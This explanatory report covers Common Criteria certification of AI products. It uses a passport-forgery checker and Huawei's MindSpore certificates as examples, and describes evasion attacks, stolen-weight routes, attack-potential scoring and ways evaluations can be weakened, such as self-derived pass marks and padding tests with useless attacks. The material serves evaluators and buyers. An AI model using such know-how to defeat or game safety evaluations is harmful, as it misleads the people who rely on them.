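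A shared profile lets buyers compare products and make conformance a condition of purchase. Identity Week's *DERMALOG's LF10 becomes first 10 print to gain BSI certification* reports that fingerprint scanners used by the German government to read one or two prints have had to reject fakes since 2018. The scanner maker DERMALOG (2020) claimed strict conformance to the 2010 profile in its security target, so the product's requirements can be compared with those of any other product that makes the same claim.

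Fixed pass marks can still be badly chosen, and they change. In 2018 the FIDO Alliance required products to be fooled less than 20 per cent of the time by most types of fake, and less than 50 per cent of the time by every type. It tightened the limit to 7 per cent in 2020 and added a lower certification level with a 15 per cent limit in 2021. It loosened its false reject limit from 3 per cent in a 2017 draft to 5 per cent in 2020. A buyer therefore needs to know which version of the requirements, and which level, a certificate covers.

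Pass marks also aren't comparable between schemes that use different attacks. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from a commercial laboratory, describes a test that uses five types of fake, with up to $300 of materials for each, and allows only 1 per cent of fakes to succeed. A product that passes this test isn't necessarily better than one that meets the FIDO Alliance's 7 per cent limit, because the two tests use different fakes and different numbers of people.

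Even a shared profile can leave important tests to the developer's choice. Biometrics iTC, an international group that writes Common Criteria requirements, has drafted a module for biometric login in which detecting fakes is a selection-based requirement, meaning it applies only if the developer picks a particular option elsewhere. Two products could therefore conform to the same module even though only one had to detect fakes.

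The best arrangement is probably a shared profile that fixes the attacks, metric and confidence level, and sets a maximum error rate but lets developers claim a lower one. Common Criteria allows this, since a profile can restrict a blank in a requirement to a range of values. The FIDO Alliance has a similar rule for false accepts. A developer may claim a rate as low as 1 in 100,000, but needs 775 test subjects to do so, compared with 245 for 1 in 10,000.

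The weakness of the FIDO arrangement is that the developer runs the larger test itself. The laboratory checks the report and whether its own results are consistent with the claim. At Levels 1 and 2, the developer must claim a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, but a clean laboratory test with 25 people is also consistent with a rate of 1 in 200. A stricter claim should require a larger independent test. For example, a profile for document checkers could set the maximum at 5 per cent and let a developer claim 1 per cent if the laboratory tries 299 forgeries instead of 59.

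## How does a laboratory test resistance to attack?

Testers who make 299 forgeries by listed methods learn how well the document checker handles those methods. They must also look for unlisted methods and work out whether an attacker with the stated ability could find and use them. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the minimum work, from reading the security target to giving the verdict.

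The regulation for EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme, names this edition of the methodology (EUR-Lex, 2025). ISO/IEC published a newer edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026, and Common Criteria (2025) collects corrections to the older one. A buyer should therefore check which edition and corrections a laboratory applied.

### Before anyone attacks

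The evaluators start with the security target, because they will judge the product against it. They can spot gaps and contradictions at this stage, but a consistent document can still be wrong about the product. Patel describes security targets that developers copied from an earlier version, with claims that are no longer true. For example, the checker's security target might still list a blurred-photograph filter that engineers removed last year. Such errors tend to surface midway through testing, when they cost the most to fix.

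Next, the evaluators reproduce the evaluated configuration by installing the product using only the developer's instructions. They confirm that its version identifier matches the one in the security target. For the checker, that identifier has to cover the weights, the score limits and the software that runs the model, since a change to any of them can change a verdict. The instructions can also conflict with the security target. Patel gives the example of a product where following the guide to the secure configuration switches off a feature the security target claims.

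The evaluators then repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. They choose the sample, which can be random, and enlarge it if their results differ from the developer's and the developer can't explain why. Repeating the tests catches false or careless records, but not weak tests. If the developer tested with only crude photocopies, the laboratory will get the same good results.

Evaluators therefore also write their own tests. Common Criteria recommends testing functions that matter most for security, are complex, or gave doubtful results in the developer's tests. It also recommends testing "innovative or unusual" features that are prominent in the marketing, a description that fits most trained models. But it advises evaluators to keep their testing effort in proportion to their other work, which makes it harder to justify spending most of the budget on attacking the model.

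It is harder to show that a product correctly refused something than to show that it worked. In Patel's example, a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, and testers can see from the record that the connection closed, but not why. Similarly, the passport checker may reject a forgery because of a flaw in the printing or because the tester's thumb covers a corner. Testers can tell which by photographing a genuine passport in the same way and seeing whether the checker accepts it.

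### Searching for weaknesses

Evaluators search for weaknesses at one of five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, shortened here to VAN.1 to VAN.5. At VAN.1, they mainly search public information. At VAN.2, they also study the design documents, without a fixed plan. At VAN.3, they concentrate on parts of the product that worried them earlier in the evaluation. At VAN.4 and VAN.5, they follow a planned method that covers all the design evidence.

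The level matters for AI products because researchers describe many attacks on trained models in conference papers and university theses. At VAN.1 and VAN.2, evaluators are not expected to know particular conference papers or theses, although the methodology lists research papers among the sources to consider. They are expected to search conference proceedings and theses only from VAN.3 upwards, so a lower-level evaluation could overlook an attack well known to specialists.

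The search results also go out of date. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators should search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more pass before the final review of their report. Searching again works best for flaws in named software, because an attack that works on many image classifiers may never get a database entry that mentions the document checker.

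From VAN.2 upwards, evaluators consider five general kinds of weakness.

| Kind of weakness | What the attacker does | Example for the document checker |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | Avoids the security function | Sends an image to the server without using the app |
| Tampering | Changes the function or the data it relies on | Replaces the weights |
| Direct attack | Defeats a mechanism that depends on chance or on many combinations | Submits altered forgeries until the checker accepts one |
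| Monitoring | Learns secrets from the product's normal operation | Uses the checker's answers to build a substitute model |
| Misuse | Benefits from poor instructions or wrong settings | Waits for an administrator to set the acceptance score too low |

An evasion attack fits best under direct attack, which the methodology illustrates with somebody guessing another user's pass number at an unguarded terminal. Pass-number guessing is much easier to analyse than evasion, because the evaluator knows how many combinations exist and a wrong guess rules out only one. In an evasion attack, a forger can learn something from a rejected forgery about which alteration to try next.

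The evaluators rank the suspected weaknesses by how likely each one is to exist, how much effort it would take to exploit, and how much control an attacker would gain. Then they try to break the product as an attacker would, which is called penetration testing. They record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, and can add new tests as they learn more. They don't have to try attacks that need more effort than the claimed level covers, but if they find a weakness that only such an attack could exploit, they report it as a residual vulnerability.

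### What an attack costs in points

To decide whether an attack is within the stated attacker's reach, evaluators add up points for five factors that measure the effort needed to discover the attack and carry it out.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 3 more for each of the next three months and 2 more for each of the two after that; over six months 19 |
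| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted (shared under confidentiality agreements) 3; sensitive (limited to certain teams) 7; critical (limited to a few people) 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | Unlimited 0; less than a day and under 10 copies of the product 1; less than a month and under 100 copies 4; more than that 10 |
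| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-made or very expensive 7; several such kinds 9 |

If an attacker could never get enough access, for example because guards would notice, the evaluators treat the attack as impossible in that environment. Otherwise, the total falls into one of five bands.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | A successful attack fails the product at |
|---|---|---|
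| 0–9 | Basic | Every level |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.3, VAN.4 and VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.4 and VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | No level |

VAN.1 and VAN.2 require resistance to Basic attackers, VAN.3 to Enhanced-Basic, VAN.4 to Moderate and VAN.5 to High. EAL4 includes VAN.3, so every attack that works against an EAL4 product has to score at least 14 points.

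A product fails if even one attack succeeds at or below the level it is claimed to resist. Every verdict starts as "inconclusive" and becomes "pass" or "fail" during the evaluation. The product passes overall only if every part passes, so an excellent login screen can't make up for a weak model. After a failure, the certification scheme determines whether the developer can repair the product and continue or has to apply again.

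### One forgery, four scores

Suppose the testers find that altering a forged page in a certain way makes the checker accept it. The app still limits each applicant to five photographs a day and shows only the verdict. The illustrative scores below compare a forger who works out the alteration with one who uses a program someone else has published.

| Factor | Secret weights, own work | Secret weights, published program | Public weights, own work | Public weights, published program |
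|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 50 days: 7 | 20 days: 4 | Two weeks: 2 | Under a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Over a month: 10 | Under a month: 4 | Under a day: 1 | Under a day: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
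| Total | 23, High | 11, Enhanced-Basic | 9, Basic | 5, Basic |

With public weights, the forger can practise on a home computer and approach the bank only once. The published program also chooses alterations so well that the forger needs 100 photographs instead of 250, and much less skill. Such automation is a growing concern. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, points out in *Artificial intelligence (AI)* that AI systems give attackers new opportunities to automate their work.

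The checker can still pass at VAN.4 when the forger's attack scores 23 points, but the same checker fails even at VAN.1 when the weights are public and the attack scores 9. A leak or a new program can therefore undo a result without any change to the product.

Even 23 is too high, because evaluators have to use the route that scores lowest. A forger could bribe one of the few employees who can read the weights. That route scores 11 points for critical knowledge and 9 for the attack once the forger has the weights, for a total of 20. If the company has also shared the file with contractors under confidentiality agreements, the knowledge counts only as restricted, and the total falls to 12. The level that the model's resistance to forgeries reaches can therefore depend on ordinary access control.

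Small judgements can also change the rating. If the expert with public weights needed three weeks instead of two, the total would rise from 9 to 11, which falls in the next band. Common Criteria says that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It lets evaluators choose values between those in the table, and says that several weaknesses together may be easier to exploit than any one of them.

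Certifiers have written detailed scoring guidance for some kinds of hardware. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, draws on past evaluations and industry advice, and covers products such as tachographs, which record drivers' hours. Evaluators of AI products would benefit from similar guidance, because the general table has no entry for the number of queries or the cost of rented computing power, and does not account for luck. Two laboratories could therefore give very different scores to an attack that works once in 100 attempts, depending on whether they count the time and access needed for the 99 failed attempts.

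### Attack the model, or the product around it?

The agenda for the annual Common Criteria conference (ICCC) in Rome listed two simultaneous talks on evaluating AI products for 1 October 2026. In one, ANSSI and Serma Safety & Security, a French company, were to present a French proposal. In the other, Ilyes Azouani of CLR Labs, a French testing company, was to present the modular protection profile built on the assets in the draft standard prEN 18282.

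In their abstract on the ICCC website, the presenters say the usual approach is to exploit the model itself. They argue that conventional testing of AI-specific assets can be a solid basis for certification, but they give no evaluation results.

The conventional approach has several advantages. One profile can cover any product with a learned model, whether it reads passports or answers questions, which is what "agnostic" means in the talk's title. Laboratories already have the staff and tools for it. The outcomes are clearer, because a tester either copies the weights or doesn't. As the scores above show, stolen weights can also make a difficult attack on the model easy.

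Conventional security testing can miss an attacker who doesn't break into anything. A forger with an altered passport uses the bank's app as intended, without stealing or changing any files. Testers could find every server secure and every password strong while the app's passport checker went on accepting forgeries. Listing correct outputs as an asset would not be enough without a requirement limiting wrong ones.

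The draft standard covers conventional security and, according to CEN and CENELEC's description of its scope, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A profile that used the standard's list of assets but included no tests of those measures would leave out an important part of the standard.

Testing the model's own behaviour under attack has the opposite strengths to server testing. It examines what the bank is paying for, and server testing cannot replace it for evasion or prompt injection. The Common Methodology gives it some support, because it requires evaluators to consider any possible attack on the product's security functions, whatever the method.

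But testers who concentrate on the model may not notice that anybody in the office can replace its weights. Their results are harder to turn into a verdict because they are usually success rates, which depend on the testers' skill and choice of attacks. The results may also go out of date faster as researchers publish better attacks and developers retrain their models.

The choice of test should follow from the security target. If the claim is that the agent never opens an account without staff approval, conventional testing of the code that enforces this rule could be enough. Testing a claim that the checker catches forged passports requires somebody to try to fool the model. A certificate covering both claims would need both kinds of test, and a modular profile seems a sensible place for them, with one module for the assets and another for the model's behaviour.

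### Attackers who adapt

Many tests of trained models report an average. If a laboratory tries n methods of attack, and method i succeeds in a share sᵢ of attempts, the average success rate is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An attacker who knows which method works best can use it every time, and succeeds at a rate of

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The maximum is never lower than the average and can be far higher. A developer could lower the average without making the product any harder to attack by persuading the laboratory to add useless methods to the test.

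Attackers can adapt their methods to a product's defences, as well as choose from known methods. Suppose a passport photograph checker accepts 40 per cent of the altered photographs in a test collection. The developer adds a step that blurs every photograph slightly, which wipes out the finest alterations, and the acceptance rate drops to 2 per cent. A forger who knows about the blurring can still make slightly coarser alterations that survive it. Retesting with the old photographs won't reveal this weakness, because their makers were trying to fool a checker that didn't blur anything.

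Language models have the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences, many of which had originally seemed almost unbeatable, and reported that attacks adapted to each defence defeated most of them.

A fair test therefore gives the testers a description of the defence and time to design attacks against it. The Common Methodology suits this quite well, because its evaluators have the design documents from VAN.2 upwards and can change their plans when they learn something from an early attempt. The fixed collection of photographs is still useful for checking that the product works as described, but it can't replace penetration testing.

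Once the testers find an attack that works, they should stop adjusting it and measure how often it succeeds on new passports. If they tried 20 variations on the same ten passports and reported the best result, some of that success would be luck. The pass mark should apply separately to each attack method within the claimed attack potential, as the FIDO Alliance's limits apply to each type of fake.

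Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence than finding one. A laboratory searches for several weeks (six for MindSpore), while criminals can keep trying for as long as the bank uses the checker. Evaluators can estimate how long an attack would take, so they can give it the points for six months without spending six months on it. But with a trained model, it is hard to know how close a failed attack came to working.

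### What limits the laboratory

The weaknesses testers find depend heavily on their access to the model. Testers who can only send queries may miss a weakness that someone with the weights would find in an afternoon. A laboratory can combine both kinds of access by using the weights to look for promising attacks and then trying them through the app. If an attack works only for someone who has the weights, its score should include the points for obtaining them.

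A developer that rents a foundation model may not be able to give the laboratory access to the model's weights, although Common Criteria requires evidence about every part of the target of evaluation. The laboratory might still test the service through its normal interface, but it should state in its report that it tested only in this way.

Under the methodology, a second evaluator who repeats a test should get the same overall result, even if details such as the time differ. This is hard to achieve with many language models because they choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. If an attack works in 20 per cent of runs, two laboratories that each try it once will disagree 32 per cent of the time. Testers therefore need to repeat each attack about as often as a real attacker could, and report the success rate so that another laboratory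 can compare it with its own.

A test set can also leak. If a test has been published on the internet, a model may have been trained on it, and will then do better than it would on new material. Private test sets last longer, but if the laboratory tells the developer which forgeries got through, the developer can train the checker on those examples and apply again. The second attempt should use new forgeries, or it will mostly measure how well the model has memorized the old ones. Laboratories should also be careful with their reports, because the certification body needs the details of each test but the developer should not get the unused examples.

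Computing costs limit how thorough the search can be. If testers try 1,000 alterations in each of 59 attacks and run each alteration ten times, they need 590,000 runs. A small image model that takes a tenth of a second per run would finish in about 16 hours. An agent that needs two minutes per task would take more than two years on a single machine. The developer has to provide resources equivalent to those it used for its own functional tests, which helps the laboratory repeat those tests, but it may not pay for a much larger search.

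The most serious limit may be evaluators' lack of expertise. They can't convincingly play an expert attacker if nobody on the team has attacked a trained model before. They may report that they found nothing, and the product will pass even if a specialist could have broken it with an attack rated at 9 points. The methodology requires evaluators to show the certification body that they are competent, but each scheme sets its own criteria. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is on the ICCC agenda to report progress on a shared competency framework for evaluators and certifiers.

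A certification body could also test the laboratory directly by planting a weakness in a model, giving the evaluators the usual time and budget, and seeing whether they find it.

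## What did the MindSpore certificates establish?

Huawei has taken two versions of MindSpore through Common Criteria evaluation, and had to write its own requirements for learned behaviour. SGS Brightsight, a commercial laboratory in Delft, tested both versions under the Dutch certification scheme. Huawei, the developer, also sponsored both evaluations.

| | MindSpore 1.2 | MindSpore 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
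| Certificate issued | 4 April 2022 | 15 April 2024 |
| Certificate expires | 4 April 2027 | 15 April 2029 |
| Certification body | TÜV Rheinland Nederland | TrustCB |
| Assurance level | EAL2 augmented | EAL4 augmented |
| Laboratory's test effort | Six weeks | Six weeks |
| Earlier site audits reused | None | Three |

"Augmented" means that Huawei added an assurance requirement from outside the standard package. In both cases, the added requirement was to have procedures for handling reports of security flaws.

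In its announcement, Huawei's MindSpore team called the 2022 certificate the first for any AI framework. This is the company's own claim, and it doesn't cover other kinds of AI products. MindSpore 1.9 appears to be the latest certified version. Its entry in sec-certs, a public database of certification documents, is titled *Huawei MindSpore 1.9* and lists no successor or maintenance update, but the database links related certificates automatically and may miss some.

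### One threat and three assumptions

MindSpore has three components. The main one trains and runs models, MindArmour attacks and hardens them, and MindInsight displays training progress. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) limits the evaluation to two uses of MindArmour on image-recognition models: creating altered images that fool a model, and hardening a model against such images. The evaluation does not cover ordinary training and inference, or individual models.

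Huawei did not define this boundary very clearly. It lists MindInsight as a component of the target of evaluation, and a few pages later as an out-of-scope supporting tool. It also describes MindArmour's privacy functions, including differential privacy and a test for membership inference, but no requirement covers them. A buyer who read only the product description could easily think the laboratory had tested them.

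The security target lists only one threat, in which an attacker alters an image so that it looks the same to a person but a protected model misclassifies it. Huawei adds that the attacker may need to know the model and its parameters, but does not specify the attacker's skill, budget or number of attempts. The security target does not list poisoning, model extraction or inference about training data as threats.

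An organisational security policy also requires MindSpore to be able to generate such images against unprotected models, so one of the two certified functions is an attack tool. This is unusual for a security product, but sensible for engineers who want to test their models before criminals attack them.

Huawei makes three assumptions:

- The computers that run MindSpore are configured securely, so attackers can't reach the data on them or passing between them.
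- The customer's application uses the appropriate MindArmour functions properly, trains on trusted data and checks the format of inputs.
- The customer doesn't retrain the model during inference.

The assumption of trusted data is reasonable because MindSpore's customers supply their own, but it leaves them to deal with poisoning. The same assumption makes the customer responsible for choosing a suitable defence, so if a hardened model proves weak, Huawei could argue that the customer picked the wrong function. The assumption about retraining excludes any application that keeps learning from its users' inputs.

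### The new requirement class

Huawei defined a class called FAI, for artificial intelligence, with two templates. The attack template, FAI_DLA.1, has blanks for the attack technique, the networks it works on, what the attacker must know, and how far the model's accuracy must fall. The defence template, FAI_DLD.1, has similar blanks, except that the last is for the accuracy the hardened model must keep.

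The security target uses the attack template twice. One requirement lists five white-box attacks, which need the model's weights. The other lists six black-box attacks and assumes that the attacker can obtain the model's raw scores, which the passport forger can't get through the bank's app. But at least one of the six ran in a setting where the attacker sees only labels.

Huawei measured the attacks and defences on two standard pairings of network and image dataset. The first was LeNet5, a small, old network, classifying handwritten digits from MNIST. The second was ResNet50, a much larger network, classifying small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories.

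Patel doubted that anyone knew what a functional requirement for a classifier should state. Huawei's defence requirement is at least a partial answer. It specifies the network, the image collection, the attack and its settings, what the attacker knows, and minimum accuracies with and without the attack, but not the number of test images or a confidence level. The requirement applies to a tool for making classifiers, so it doesn't show that anyone has certified a classifier.

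Neither security target contains any requirement from the standard catalogue, so the certificates do not cover passwords, encryption or audit logs. A conventional flaw, such as a crash caused by a malformed model file, could change the verdict only if it affected the attack or hardening functions.

### Where the pass marks came from

The most demanding defence test uses an attack called projected gradient descent. The attack uses the model's weights to calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error. It moves each value by up to 4/255 in that direction, then pulls back any value more than 8/255 from the original. It does this five times. MindArmour hardens a model by generating attacked images and training the model to classify them correctly.

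Hardening raised the share of attacked photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly from zero to 43.55 per cent. It also lowered the share for ordinary photographs from 94.93 to 83.49 per cent, a drop of about 11 percentage points.

The security target has four such tests. The one-step attack is a simpler version that makes a single change of the full permitted size.

| Network and attack | Attacked images, before hardening | Ordinary images, after hardening | Pass mark | Attacked images, after hardening | Pass mark |
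|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, one step | 37.66% | 98.35% | 78.68% | 93.51% | 74.81% |
| LeNet5, five steps | 11.52% | 97.86% | 78.29% | 93.93% | 75.14% |
| ResNet50, one step | 15.98% | 85.62% | 68.45% | 60.41% | 48.33% |
| ResNet50, five steps | 0.00% | 83.49% | 66.79% | 43.55% | 34.84% |

Huawei calculated every pass mark by taking 80 per cent of its own result. For ResNet50 under the five-step attack:

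0.8 × 83.49 = 66.79

0.8 × 43.55 = 34.84

(The 68.45 in the table should be 68.50, which looks like a slip.)

Huawei set the pass marks at 80 per cent of its own results, so those results could not have failed. If its hardened model had classified only 10 per cent of attacked photographs correctly, the rate expected from random guessing among ten categories, the pass mark would have been 8 per cent.

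The attack functions have a similar rule. If x is the model's accuracy after Huawei's own attack, another run of the attack passes if accuracy falls below

x + 0.2(1 − x)

The five-step attack reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 0, so its limit is 20 per cent. The Carlini and Wagner attack left the same network 64.38 per cent accurate, so its limit is 71.50 per cent. An attack that did nothing would pass, because it would leave accuracy at 94.93 per cent, below its limit of 95.94 per cent.

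Huawei justifies measuring effects on standard networks and datasets by saying that this is common practice for frameworks. Some tolerance is reasonable, because training the same network twice can give slightly different results. The pass marks are useful as a regression test, which checks that the delivered software still does roughly what it did when its developer measured it. Meeting them can't show whether the defence is good enough, because nobody derived them from what an attacker could do or what a customer could accept.

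Even for a regression test, 20 per cent is a wide margin. If the test used 10,000 images, the usual number for CIFAR-10, random variation in which images were chosen would move the 43.55 per cent result by only about one percentage point either way. The pass mark is almost nine points below that result. Huawei's hardened ResNet50 misclassified 16.51 per cent of ordinary photographs, but a model that misclassified 33.21 per cent would still pass.

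The pass marks also fit poorly with Huawei's objective, which is for MindSpore to provide a model with "high image classification accuracy" under attack. An accuracy of 34.84 per cent is not high in the ordinary sense. Huawei's full explanation of how the requirement achieves the objective is "Direct coverage".

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Each defence was tested only against the attack that MindArmour used to train it. The model hardened with one-step attacks scored 60.41 per cent against one-step attacks, but Huawei gives no figure for it against the five-step attack, which did much more damage to the unprotected network. Huawei also gives no defence figures for the other nine attacks in the security target, although an attacker could use any of them.

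The hardened model's accuracy is therefore at most 43.55 per cent against an attacker who can use the five-step attack or a better one. More steps, or a method adapted to the defence, could reduce it further. One set of CIFAR-10 networks from the verification competition had a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent at the same limit of 8/255. That figure covers every permitted change, whereas MindSpore's pass mark, which was slightly lower, covers only one attack program. However, those networks classified only 57 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, so a customer might still prefer Huawei's model.

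Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) gives the same defence figures, to four decimal places. Only three black-box attack results differ between the two versions, none by more than about one percentage point. The later document's change history lists an update to the black-box results in November 2023 but no new defence measurements. Huawei probably carried the old defence figures over, although a fixed random seed could also reproduce them exactly. The laboratory still had to test version 1.9 against the pass marks, so this doesn't undermine the pass, but the published figure of 43.55 per cent may describe a model hardened with the older version.

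### What the laboratory did

*Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) and Brown's report on version 1.9 describe almost the same tests. Huawei supplied test scripts that covered each functional requirement and the software's interfaces. The evaluators repeated all the tests, although the methodology requires only a sample. They also ran tests to confirm the product's version and tried MindArmour's attack images on other AI models.

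For penetration testing, the evaluators used images generated with other AI frameworks to attack models that MindSpore had hardened. This is a sensible extra check, since a defence might work against MindArmour's version of an attack because of a quirk in the code, and testing with another framework's version could reveal that.

The evaluators found no exploitable vulnerability in either version. The reports omit the names of the other frameworks and the attacks, the number of images, and the success rates. It is also unclear whether the testers calculated the attacks using the hardened model's own weights. If they instead transferred images generated against another model, the test was considerably easier to pass.

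"No exploitable vulnerability" has a narrow meaning here. The hardened ResNet50 was wrong on 56.45 per cent of photographs under the five-step attack, which anyone can run by downloading MindArmour. If the photographs that the model already got wrong stayed wrong, the attack turned about 48 per cent of its right answers into wrong ones. This does not count as an exploitable vulnerability because it violates no functional requirement. The defence requirement allows the model to be wrong on about 65 per cent of attacked photographs.

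The laboratory also may not have been fully independent. According to the announcement by MindSpore's team, Huawei worked with SGS Brightsight to set the security objectives for AI frameworks. If so, the laboratory helped to write the objectives that it then judged, and the certification body was the only outsider who could object that they were too easy. However, the announcement is promotional and may only be referring to the comments that evaluators normally make on a draft security target. Zhang Kaifan, the laboratory's chief operating officer in Asia, said in the announcement that the security functions of AI products had not yet been settled, and somebody had to make a first attempt.

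### From EAL2 to EAL4

The second certificate is much stronger than the first in one respect. At EAL4, the evaluation included source code and raised the assumed attack potential from Basic to Enhanced-Basic. To check the security of Huawei's development sites, the laboratory drew extensively on three earlier audit reports.

The threat, the assumptions and the accuracy a hardened model must keep all stayed the same. A customer who moved from version 1.2 to version 1.9 would have better evidence that Huawei had implemented the hardening functions as designed, but no evidence that they worked better. Assuming a stronger attacker makes little difference when the requirement already allows an attacker who knows the weights to succeed often.

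Some governments are not obliged to recognise the higher level. For products that follow no shared protection profile, such as MindSpore, the international recognition arrangement covers only assurance components up to EAL2 and flaw handling. A separate European agreement covers EAL4.

The first certification report also mislabels the product. Brown and colleagues conclude that MindSpore 1.2 is "CC Part 2 conformant", which would mean that all its functional requirements come from the standard catalogue. Huawei's security target claims "CC Part 2 extended", and all its functional requirements come from the new FAI class. The report for version 1.9 has the correct label. The mistake is probably clerical and doesn't affect the tests, but anyone who relied on the label would not have learned that Huawei wrote its own requirements.

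### What a buyer may infer

If the document checker's developer used MindSpore 1.9 to harden its passport model, it could reasonably conclude that, on LeNet5 and ResNet50, MindArmour's attack and hardening functions do broadly what Huawei describes, and that a laboratory examined the code behind them. The developer can also check that it has the evaluated software, because the security target includes a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) for each package.

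Packages that match the hashes may still run in a configuration that differs from the evaluated one. MindSpore depends on software libraries outside the boundary, and Huawei specifies most of them only by a minimum version. A customer who installs MindSpore today may therefore combine the certified packages with libraries released after the evaluation.

The company can't conclude that its passport model resists forgeries. Passport photographs are larger and more detailed than CIFAR-10 images, the model may have a different structure, and a forger is not limited to small pixel changes. To find out, the company would have to attack its own hardened model. MindArmour's attack functions would be a good start, and are arguably the more useful half of what Huawei certified, because they can expose a model's weaknesses without anyone having to trust a defence.

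The bank learns nothing about the checker from the framework's certificate, even if the company truthfully advertises the checker as "built with a framework certified to EAL4". The same applies to Huawei's own applications. Its cloud text-recognition service, which MindSpore's team built with the framework, was assessed separately.

The defence template could still be useful for a product like the checker. The developer could fill in the template with the passport model, the forger's methods and budget, and a maximum success rate set before anyone measured the model. If the model then failed, the bank would learn that such a forger could succeed more often than the limit allowed.

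The certificate from TÜV Rheinland Nederland (2022) applies only to the evaluated version and configuration of MindSpore, and the certification body gives no endorsement or warranty. Because attack methods improve, both certification reports advise customers to decide how long they will wait before requesting a re-assessment from the sponsor. For MindSpore, that means asking Huawei to pay for another evaluation. Customers who regularly test attacks on their own models could use the results to decide when to ask.

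## What do the evaluation report and the certificate tell a buyer?

A bank considering buying the document checker sees much less of the evaluation than the certification body did. The laboratory's account of its tests normally stays confidential, so the bank has to rely on three public documents, one of which the developer wrote.

| Document | Author | Main reader | Contents | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
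| Security target | Developer | The laboratory, and later the buyer | Boundary, assumptions, threats, claimed requirements | Yes, sometimes without design details |
| Evaluation technical report | Laboratory | Certification body | Verdicts with reasons, test effort, weaknesses found | Normally no |
| Certification report | Certification body | Buyers | Summary of the evaluation and advice on using the product | Yes |
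| Certificate | Certification body | Buyers, especially purchasing staff | Product, version, assurance level, dates | Yes |

### What the laboratory tells the certification body

The Common Methodology sets the minimum contents of the evaluation technical report. The evaluators identify the product, the security target, the developer and the sponsor. They describe the product's main components, list their methods and tools, and disclose anything that constrained their work. They give and explain a verdict for each assurance requirement.

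The evaluators also list their observation reports, the notes they write during an evaluation to ask for clarification or point out a problem. Each note records how serious the problem is and who has to resolve it. A bank could learn a lot from that list, for example that the developer removed the model from the boundary halfway through the evaluation.

At VAN.3, the evaluators record every exploitable or residual vulnerability with its source, the requirement it breaks and the points for each of the five attack factors, so the record is roughly a list of ways to beat the checker and how difficult each one is.

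Even this confidential report is a summary. Under Common Criteria, it need only describe the approach to penetration testing, the amount of testing and the overall outcome, not each test and its result. The step-by-step records are separate, so the report could omit the number of forgeries tried. The sponsor may receive only a copy with sensitive material removed.

### What the European scheme makes public

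In December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* replaced the list of contents for certification reports under EUCC. The certification body must now describe the testing effort of both the developer and the evaluators, including its approach, configuration and depth. It must also describe threats that the evaluated functions do not counter, but only "if deemed relevant" for a potential user. In its comments, the certification body may mention shortcomings that the laboratory discovered.

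The earlier list, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), required details of how the product met each assurance requirement. The new list omits those details. The change probably helps buyers overall, since they need to know about the testing more than about the paperwork. But "depth" is vague, and neither list requires the number of attacks or their success rates. Neither explicitly requires residual vulnerabilities to be reported, so a product can pass with a known weakness that its buyers never hear about.

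The amendment also requires ENISA to publish the security target for every EUCC certificate, in English. The developer may remove proprietary design details from the public copy, but must keep the security objectives, all the security requirements, and any threats and assumptions a reader needs to understand the scope. For an AI product, this means the attack methods, the dataset and the error limit become public if the developer writes them into a functional requirement, but probably not if only the laboratory writes them down. MindSpore's accuracy figures, for instance, appear in Huawei's security target but not in the certification reports.

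The certificate itself includes none of this. sec-certs' *ZTE IPN Solution v1.2* reproduces the certificate's fields for network equipment that TrustCB certified under EUCC on 4 July 2026. They include the version, the laboratory, the assurance level (EAL3 with procedures for reporting flaws), the vulnerability analysis level (VAN.2) and the expiry date of 4 July 2031. A buyer has to open the 57-page security target to find the developer's assumptions, one of which is that the network is trusted. The database's software found codes for five assumptions and about 20 functional requirements there, but none in the 22-page certification report. The report may still describe some of them in words.

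### A reading order for the buyer

It makes sense to start with the points that could make the rest irrelevant. For example, if the certificate covers a different version of the product, the bank has no reason to study the threats.

| Step | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact version | Certificate; component list in the certification report | A version number for the software but no identifier for the weights |
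| 2. Boundary | Security target; certification report | The certificate carries the product's full name, but the model is outside the boundary |
| 3. Assumptions | Security target | Nobody at the bank can say who makes sure that an assumption holds |
| 4. Threats | Security target | An attacker with no stated skill or access, or no threat to correct outputs |
| 5. Claimed requirements | Security target | "Robust" without an error limit, or a limit that the developer calculated from its own results |
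| 6. Test effort | Certification report | Weeks of work, but no named attacks or number of trials |
| 7. Residual vulnerabilities | Comments in the certification report; otherwise ask the developer | No mention of any, and a developer who won't answer |
| 8. Validity date | Certificate; ENISA's website | A future expiry date for a version that the developer no longer sells |

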